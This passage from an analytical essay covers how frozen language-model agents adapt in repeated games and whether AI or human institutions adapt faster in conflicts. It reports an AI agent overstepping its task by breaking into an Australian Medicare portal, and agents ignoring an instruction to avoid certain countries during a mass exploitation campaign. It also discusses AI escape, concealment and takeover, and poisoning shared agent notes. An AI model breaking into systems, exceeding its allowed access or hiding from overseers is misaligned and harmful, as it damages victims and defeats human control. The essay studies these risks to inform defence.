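1. A second model reads the earlier negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves and imitates it.
2. The agent thinks of five different strategies and writes a message for each.
3. It plays out the rest of the negotiation against the imitation, once for each message.
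4. It sends the message that led to the best result.

This is a version of fictitious play that uses an imitation of the opponent instead of a count of its moves. The agent now improved over the 20 negotiations, and the imitation became more accurate as the record grew. The agent also did better than several existing methods when the opponent used those methods to adapt. The method also helped Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, but Claude's gain as a buyer was only slightly larger than the gain from ordinary extended reasoning, and the difference could be due to chance. No weights changed in any of these tests. The model could already write a good imitation of its opponent, but without being prompted it either didn't do so or didn't do it well enough to help.

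*Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) applies the same idea to written policies. The model reads a summary of the opponent's average policy so far, then writes a new policy to beat it.

An agent that relies on a guess about its opponent also needs to know when to ignore that guess. *SAGE* (2026) gives examples from Goofspiel, a game in which two players use cards numbered 1 to 5 to bid for prizes worth 1 to 5 points. In one match, the equilibrium strategy almost always bid 5 for the biggest prize. But the agent was 94% confident that its opponent would bid very little for big prizes, so it bid 2, beat the opponent's 1 and won the match 14 to 1. The low bid was a gamble, since a wrong guess would have lost it a third of all the points in the game. In another situation, the agent rejected its guess and bid 5, which was sure to beat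 the opponent's possible bids of 3 and 4.

### Memory, tools and retraining

A system built around a frozen model can change in several other ways, most of them slower than reading the record:

| What changes | When it can change | What lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the session | Every round | Nothing, unless someone saves it |
| Saved notes and written skills | During or after a session | Whatever later sessions read |
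| The instructions, the tools and the choice of model | Whenever the operator decides | The new set-up, until the next change |
| The weights | When the developer retrains the model | The new version, wherever operators install it |

Saved notes can greatly improve the performance of a model with frozen weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents that store lessons from feedback while their weights stay frozen. On 24 consecutive tasks with four attempts each, Mistral Large succeeded in 2 of 96 attempts without stored lessons and 22 of 96 with them. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 13 successes to 19. Most attempts still failed, and the tasks had no opponent trying to make the stored lessons useless.

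An opponent who is also learning makes it harder to tell which lessons are worth keeping. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies this in an auction with four agents, all using the same frozen Qwen3.5 model. Each agent privately knows what the item is worth to it, a random value *v* between 0 and 1. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. If the other three each bid 75% of their value, a bid *b* of up to 0.75 wins with probability (*b*/0.75)<sup>3</sup>. The agent's expected profit is then proportional to (*v* − *b*)*b*<sup>3</sup>, which is highest when *b* = 0.75*v*. So everyone bidding 75% of their value is an equilibrium.

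The agents started with a written skill, an instruction to bid 90% of their value, and could revise it over 15 generations. In one condition, they rewrote their skills after reading what had just happened. The four agents together made almost four changes per generation, and their bids drifted away from equilibrium. In the other condition, the program compared each revision with the old skill in 64 matched auctions against opponents drawn from recent generations, and kept the revision only if it earned more. The agents made fewer than one change per generation and ended less than half as far from equilibrium.

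When everyone is changing at once, an agent can easily misread a loss, because its new skill may have been better even though the others improved more. Testing against past opponents reduces this problem, much as training against past champions reduced cycles in Core War. But nobody ran the same method without the acceptance test, so we can't tell how much the test contributed. In a second game, where firms chose how much to produce, both groups moved towards equilibrium and the difference between them was much smaller.

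Operators can adapt too. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) treats model choice as a game in which two operators each pick a model from a portfolio every round and learn from the results. They may stop picking a frozen model that keeps losing, even though the model itself has learned nothing.

Retraining changes the weights, but they are frozen again once training stops, and the new version may have learned only how to beat the opponents it trained against. Xie and colleagues evaluated a small Qwen model after reinforcement learning. In 50-round hide-and-seek matches, it won by 33 to 38 points against a program that repeats its choice after a win and switches after a loss. It roughly broke even against a program that reasons about the player's learning, and lost to GPT-5.4 by 9 points as a seeker and 18 as a hider.

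### Why deployed weights stay frozen

Continual learning means updating the weights repeatedly as new experience arrives. Researchers can already do this in the laboratory. Garcia Segura and colleagues, for example, updated small models after every 20 rounds. But papers on deployed agents from the second half of 2026 still treat frozen weights as the normal case and propose workarounds, such as the stores of lessons in *Learning on the Job*.

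Computing expense is only part of the reason deployed models keep their weights frozen. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is losing its certification. After release, a model accumulates benchmark results, safety reviews, integration tests and sometimes formal approval from outside the company, all of which apply to one exact set of weights. If the weights changed every night, yesterday's safety review would describe a model that no longer existed. *In-Cell Learning* proposes updates that leave the released file unchanged, but acknowledges that one step in its argument remains unresolved.

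This gives developers a reason to keep weights frozen even if continual learning works well. Notes and instructions can change a system's behaviour too, so a review of the weights alone doesn't cover everything the system might do. But operators can read notes and delete them if something goes wrong.

### Newer models

The models in these experiments were out of date by late 2026. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1, and Sohail and colleagues collected their data in 2025. GPT-5.4 is more recent, but it predates GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

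Models have improved quickly. Fan and colleagues (2024) found that in ten-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-3.5 did no better than random play, and GPT-4 could model its opponents, but less well than people. By GPT-5.1, the models were ahead of people. GPT-5.4's trouble working out its opponent's beliefs may therefore be temporary.

None of these repeated-game experiments included the newer models. GENSTRAT included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but it used single deals, so they had little chance to learn about a particular opponent. *Environment Duels* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some related evidence. In that study, nine models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote interactive puzzles for one another. Each model then saw how the others had played and could revise each of its puzzles once.

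The revisions made the puzzles harder on average, cutting the success rate from 85% to 79%. But GPT-5.6 Sol's puzzles hardly changed in difficulty, and Claude Opus 5's changed less than average, although these two were the best at solving puzzles. Jin and colleagues suggest that strong models may be overconfident in their first designs. The two models may also have had less to learn from the attempts they saw, because nearly all came from weaker solvers.

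The study also compared every pair of models by how well each solved the other's puzzles. None of the 84 groups of three formed a cycle, whereas deciding each pair by coin flip would have produced 21 cycles on average. This fits the idea that skill can outweigh cycles among capable general systems. It is little evidence on whether adaptation removes cycles, because each model revised its puzzles only once and carried nothing over from one puzzle to the next when solving.

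### One weakness, many copies

Operators may run the same model in millions of sessions at once, and each session starts with the same weights. Suppose a trick wins ten rounds before the model finds a counter. A person who remembered the trick would lose those ten rounds only once. If opponents used the trick in a million separate sessions, the model would lose ten million rounds, even though it adapted in every session.

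Attackers can also practise. If an attack fails, they can open a new session and try something else against a model that has no memory of the first attempt. This resembles the thought experiment in which a time traveller plays the same Go professional millions of times. Attackers may not even need the real target for this, because they can practise on another copy of the same model. A copy could also help them predict the target's moves. When both negotiators ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Liu and colleagues used a different model to imitate the opponent, so that their results wouldn't depend on a model imitating itself.

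Copies given the same text don't always make the same move, because most systems pick words partly at random, but they have the same odds of making each move. A trick that works in 30% of practice sessions should therefore work in about 30% of other sessions. Sohail and colleagues found that runs of one model with one prompt varied very little, while people differed a great deal from one another. A trick that works on one person may fail on the next, so an attacker learns less from each success against a person than from each success against a model.

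In practice, operators often give copies of a model different instructions, tools and notes, any of which might block an attack. In the inspection game, adding one instruction changed DeepSeek from almost always shirking to switching in 39% of rounds. The amount of protection depends on the weakness, because different instructions can easily change a habit but are less likely to correct a blind spot that comes from the weights.

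A shared store of notes would let lessons from one session reach the others, but it would also let mistakes spread. An opponent could lose on purpose to teach one copy a false lesson, then exploit every copy that read it. Testing each lesson before sharing it, as Zhang, Xia and colleagues did with revised skills, would reduce this risk but slow learning.

### Adaptive during a session, mostly fixed between updates

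Within a session, a language model is an adaptive player. The best models in these experiments found simple patterns sooner than people did, and they avoided losing to bots that exploited most people. They were much less reliable when the opponent was also modelling them, so an opponent who adapts well may still stay ahead.

The way the model learns from the record stays fixed, because it depends on the weights. If the model tends to rely too much on the last few rounds, it will do so in every session, and an opponent who discovers this can exploit it even while the model's moves keep changing. Between updates, the model's copies as a group are also close to a fixed player, because every copy with the same instructions and no saved notes starts with the same move probabilities, whatever happened in other sessions.

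An operator who learns of a weakness in a frozen language model can, within minutes, add a written warning to the instructions its copies share. Nobody could warn KataGo about cyclic groups this way, because its input was the position on the board. None of these experiments tested such warnings against a determined attacker. But GPT-5.4 was far better at using correct information about its opponent than at inferring it from play, which suggests that a good warning might help more than leaving each copy to discover the attack on its own.

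## Which side adapts faster in a conflict between AI and human institutions?

An operator can warn every copy of a language model about a trick within minutes, but only after somebody notices it. In June 2026 an AI agent at OpenAI broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI's security team had no record of it for almost two months. In a serious conflict between people and AI systems, delays like this could matter more than how cleverly either side reasons.

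### How a conflict differs from a match

A Go match has fixed rules, a visible board and usually the chance of a rematch. An open-ended conflict, such as an AI system trying to escape its developers' control, may have none of these.

Nobody in such a conflict has a complete list of the possible moves. A rock-paper-scissors player who has never heard of the well can ask about the rules before starting, but a company can't look up every way into its network. The rules can also change during the conflict. A legislature can ban a product, and an attacker who can't break the software can deceive the staff instead.

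The losing side may also not survive to use what it learned from a defeat. OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot lost a game on Monday and came back stronger on Thursday, which was possible only because the loss did it no serious harm.

Finally, a side may not know that it is losing. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, reports that intruders in 2025 typically spent 14 days inside a victim's network before anyone detected them. In espionage cases the median was 122 days. Many organisations keep their activity records for only 90 days, so when they detect an intrusion that long, they may be unable to tell how the intruders got in. Nearly half of all victims first heard about the intrusion from someone else.

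Computer security has all these features, and researchers have measured it for years, so it offers the best available evidence on how fast each side adapts. But nearly all the attackers in these data are people, some of them using AI. The data can show how quickly institutions respond to a faster opponent, but not what an AI with its own aims would do.

### A simple rate model

Suppose attackers find a new weakness in a company's systems every 10 days on average, and each weakness stays open for 30 days. Over a year they find 36.5 weaknesses, which are open for a total of 1,095 days. Spread over 365 days, that makes an average of three open at any time. In general,

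average number open = rate of discovery × average time each one stays open.

Queueing theorists call this Little's law. If the company repairs each weakness in 5 days instead of 30, the average falls to 0.5. If repairs still took 30 days, the company could reach that average only by making weaknesses so rare that attackers found one every 60 days.

The formula applies to either side. An AI system's weaknesses are the tricks people can use against it, and its repair time is how long the system or its developers take to find a way to counter them.

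If discoveries come at random and independently of one another, an average of half an open weakness still means that at least one is open 39% of the time, compared with 95% when the average is three. To bring this down to 1%, the company would have to repair each weakness within about two and a half hours.

In the model, every day of exposure is also equally bad, but in practice one loss may be final. Suppose each open weakness has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of leading to a disaster that the company can't recover from. Even if only half a weakness is open on average, the chance of disaster is about 17% over one year and 84% over ten. A side that faces this kind of loss has to make sure that no single weakness leads to disaster, in addition to making repairs quickly.

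Two more assumptions often fail. The model counts all weaknesses equally, but attackers may combine several minor ones into a serious attack. It also assumes that repair time doesn't depend on how many other weaknesses are waiting. If the company can repair only one every 12 days while attackers find one every 10, the backlog grows by about six a year, and each new weakness waits longer than the last.

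### From disclosure to attack

When somebody discloses a flaw in a program, attackers need an exploit, a method that uses the flaw to break in, and defenders need to install a patch, an update that removes it. Mandiant has tracked how long attackers take. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an essay published by the venture capital firm a16z, collect its figures:

| Period | Average days from disclosure to attack |
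|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 |
| 2020–21 | 44 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 | −7 |

A negative number means the average attack came before disclosure. According to Kutscher, the 2025 figure means attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. If so, even a defender who installs every patch immediately is too late.

These averages cover only flaws that attackers exploited, which historically were only about 6% of published flaws. A few flaws that spies used in secret for months can also pull the average down a lot. Other measures show the same trend less dramatically. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. In the security company Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, the median time before a flaw joined this list fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. Rapid7 also found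 that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

### From disclosure to repair

Organisations, meanwhile, have become slower to patch flaws. Verizon's annual study of data breaches covered more than 13,000 organisations. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*, the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations completely fixed 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% a year earlier.

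Other sources give very different repair times, partly because they measure different things. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports a median of 9 days between detection and closure. That analysis, by the security company Qualys, counts each affected copy of a flaw separately. If a firm has the same flaw on 100 machines, it may fix most of them in a week but take six weeks to fix the last one, which may be all an attacker needs. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis by the credit-rating company Moody's, which found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to exploit.

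The Qualys figures separate the two parts of the rate model. The median stayed at 9 days, so defenders weren't working more slowly. But over four years, the number of cases involving flaws on CISA's list rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million. The number still open after 28 days rose from 31 million to 184 million, even though their share of the total fell from 45% to 35%. In the rate model, the rise in the rate of discovery outweighed a modest improvement in repair time.

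Part of that rise may reflect Qualys monitoring more machines rather than more danger. Qualys also sells repair tools, so it has a reason to argue, as Abbasi does, that only automation can close the gap. But the Verizon study also found an increase. The median organisation had 16 flaws from CISA's list to patch, up from 11.

Patching is also only one part of defence. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of the breaches Verizon studied and 32% of Mandiant's cases, but only 7% of Rapid7's. In 44% of Rapid7's cases, they logged in to real accounts that lacked multi-factor authentication. Institutions already know how to fix that problem, and the fix doesn't depend on patching flaws before attackers exploit them.

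### What AI has changed so far

Attackers overtook defenders before AI agents could hack well. Ezra and Zhang make this point themselves, and Kutscher doesn't regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches. In *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon does say AI has cut the time to exploit known flaws from months to hours. But according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers thought overloaded patching teams explained more of the rise in exploitation than AI did. Their data end in October 2025.

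Stronger evidence comes from 2026. On 31 August, one person set a few hundred AI agents to work on a print-management program that many schools use. Ezra and Zhang describe what happened:

1. The agents built a test lab and wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier.
2. They got a list of targets from a service that scans the internet.
3. They broke into their first victim less than four hours after starting from nothing.
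4. The next morning, they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries. The agents ran on a cheap model that anyone can download. They didn't follow an instruction to avoid 28 countries, so even the attacker didn't fully control them.

For comparison, a 2017 RAND study found that professionals took a median of 22 days to build an exploit. No school could have patched its print server in four hours, but four days had passed since disclosure. An organisation that patched within three days would have been safe from this campaign, but one that took 43 days, the median Verizon reported, would not have been.

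Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) is the best review of what the strongest models add. In April, Anthropic had judged its Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and offered it to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of the ability to build exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

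The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Elsewhere, its main advantage was probably in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious, which saves human experts time.

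The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. But Quinn reported for the news site Digit that the tests couldn't show whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

Defenders gain from AI too, because they can use it to search their own code before anyone else does. If a developer fixes a flaw before releasing a program, attackers never get the chance to exploit it. Fixing a flaw after release is riskier, because attackers can learn from the patch what was wrong and use AI to easily write an exploit for machines that haven't installed it yet. Finding more flaws can therefore make organisations that are slow to install patches less safe, at least for a while.

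People also have to read the reports. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that reports have multiplied while the capacity to act on them has stayed flat, and that some programmes that accept reports from outside researchers have closed because of the backlog. Epoch AI concluded that if capabilities like those of Mythos became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Others doubt patching can ever be fast enough. Coker (2026) reports in *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* that Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec wants organisations to assume that attackers will get in and to limit what they can do next.

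### Ninety-two days in Australia

The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian website was supposed to be researching medical spending. It had failed to get non-public data from one agency and then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released to parliament:

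| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks in | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has a record of the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the weakness | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office hears of it | 19 September | 92 |

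Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). The timeline supports him. The government used nine of the 92 days, while OpenAI took at least 29 to send an email after recording the incident. That email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody saw it for a day and a half.

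OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, so the delay probably did little harm. But the security team found the incident only in a later review of billions of runs, even though the agent made no known attempt to hide and OpenAI had complete control of it and a log of its actions. An AI system that tried to conceal a break-in would presumably be harder to catch.

### Replacing the internet's locks

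Institutions can move faster when they take a threat seriously. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and did not publish their methods.

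Governments had already been preparing to switch to post-quantum cryptography, new standards designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. The weaknesses don't affect these standards, so the question was how fast everyone could switch. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), the US government had already moved its deadline from 2035 to 2030 earlier in the year. Google's target is 2029.

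These are plans, and organisations often miss such deadlines. Still, two companies cut the schedule for a job from several years to about seven months, which suggests that much of the original timeline reflected priorities rather than technical limits. A government has far more equipment to replace, some of it in places where nobody can update it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which oversees the security of the most sensitive US networks, warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

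In cryptography, too, a loss can become irreversible before anyone notices it. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, which they could read later if they found a way to break the encryption. Suppose an agency needs its messages to stay secret for ten years and takes four years to switch to stronger encryption. A message it sends just before the switch must stay secret until year 14, so a break at any time before then could expose recorded messages that still need to be secret. Switching faster would protect future messages, but not those an adversary has already recorded.

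The new standards may need replacing too. In the same week, Anthropic published separate research that slightly weakened the mathematical case for two of them. Anthropic found no practical way to break them but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Otto reports that the NSA therefore stressed the ability to replace an algorithm as much as the strength of any one algorithm. In the rate model, a system that its owners can quickly change again is worth more than one that just has no known weakness today.

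### Four views on whether people can keep up

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would lose a conflict with a much smarter AI, even though nobody can say how. They compare this to playing a strong chess program, where one can confidently predict the winner but not the moves. In a conflict, the winning move might not look possible in advance. The Aztecs who first saw Spanish ships could not have guessed that the strangers had sticks that killed from a distance. Such surprises are most likely in areas people understand poorly.

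Yudkowsky and Soares also think that people would get only one real attempt. Developers can test their methods on AIs that are too weak to take over, but the methods then have to work the first time on one that is strong enough. In the rate model, this would mean that weaknesses stay open indefinitely because no defender can see them, and that nobody can undo the loss.

The cryptographic findings partly support this argument, since experts had relied on mathematics with weaknesses they hadn't noticed. But people were running the models, and defenders received the findings first. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion also depends on an AI that is far more capable than its opponents, acts against them and can keep its plans secret. The security data can't show whether such a system will exist.

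In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change. They distinguish what AI can do from how widely people use it. Organisations have to rearrange their work around a new technology, which took factories several decades after electric motors arrived. They are especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor think this delay gives institutions time to respond. They also expect defenders to benefit from AI, and argue that an AI's capabilities give it power only if people give it the access it needs to act.

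Slow adoption of AI protects people from handing over too much control too soon, but it mainly affects those who need approval, a budget or customers' trust. The schools that ran the print servers needed these things, but the person who attacked the servers did not. When attackers adopt AI quickly and defenders slowly, that difference in speed adds to the danger.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that as the cost of building a given AI falls, more people can get hold of it, so restricting access stops working and society has to reduce the harm it causes. They divide the possible responses into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage afterwards. For the attack on the print servers, this could mean making such attacks riskier for the attacker, installing patches automatically and keeping backups that an intruder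 can't delete. Backups would help even if the other two measures failed, which makes them valuable against attacks that nobody foresaw, though they can't help with a loss that has no remedy.

A new AI capability usually appears first in a few expensive models and becomes cheap and common later. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer". She argues that society should use it to prepare rather than try to permanently stop the capability from spreading.

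Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview was an attempt to create such a buffer. How much it helped depends on the slowest step. If a capability takes six months to spread, and developers need four months to find and fix a flaw, their customers have two months to install the patch. Most organisations could do that at the median pace Verizon reported, but not at the one Moody's reported. No buffer helps owners of machines that no longer receive updates unless they use the time to replace or disconnect those machines.

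### What institutions have that a game player lacks

Human institutions contain many people who think differently. Suppose 20 analysts each have a 10% chance of noticing an attack. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one notices is 88%. If all 20 rely on the same AI tool and miss whatever it misses, the chance stays at 10%. Institutions that use copies of one model to watch for attacks may gain speed but lose this advantage, since copies share weaknesses.

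An institution may need many people to act on an attack that one person can notice. If five offices must approve a shutdown in turn and each takes a day, the attack continues for five days after someone has recognised it. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI had the information at least four weeks before anyone who could repair the portal did.

Institutions can also change the conditions of the conflict, because they own the data centres, control the electricity supply and make the laws. In the early 2000s, after a series of computer worms, Microsoft stopped adding features to Windows for two months to work on security, and later shipped an update with a firewall switched on by default. Ezra and Zhang point out that one company could make these changes for a large share of the world's computers, whereas today's exposed systems come from thousands of suppliers.

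Perhaps human institutions' greatest advantage is that developers can retrain an AI or switch it off, which no Go player can do to an opponent. But people can only use this power if they know something is wrong, can reach every copy and are willing to accept what they lose by stopping it. OpenAI could have stopped its agent at any time on 19 June, but evidently nobody knew there was a reason to. The agents that attacked the print servers used a downloadable model, so its developer couldn't switch off copies on other people's machines.

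### When thinking faster stops helping

Thinking faster helps less when other steps take up most of the time. Suppose a company takes 30 days to repair a weakness, with one day to write the patch, six to test it and 23 to wait for the monthly maintenance session. An AI that wrote the patch a thousand times faster would save less than a day. If a new weakness appeared every 10 days, the average number unrepaired would fall only from 3 to 2.9. Nightly maintenance sessions would instead cut the repair to about eight days and the average to 0.8.

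The same arithmetic limits an AI that has to act in the physical world. It can't speed up a delivery or the growth of a cell culture by thinking faster. Slow feedback also limits how fast a side can adapt. If it has to wait 30 days to learn whether a move worked, it can make only about 12 attempts a year that each build on the last, however quickly it analyses the results. A capable AI could reduce these delays by running many trials at once, learning more from each or choosing a plan without slow steps. Attacks on software have few slow steps, so anyone generalising from them would probably overestimate how quickly an AI could gain an advantage in building factories or weapons.

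Some of the largest gains in speed have come from preparation rather than faster thinking. Criminals who break into a network often pass access to another group that steals or locks the data. Kutscher reports that the median time for this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in.

Defenders can prepare in the same way, by deciding who may disconnect a system and on what evidence. A direct contact between OpenAI and Services Australia might have avoided the day and a half that the email sat unread, but it would not have shortened the 83 days before OpenAI sent it.
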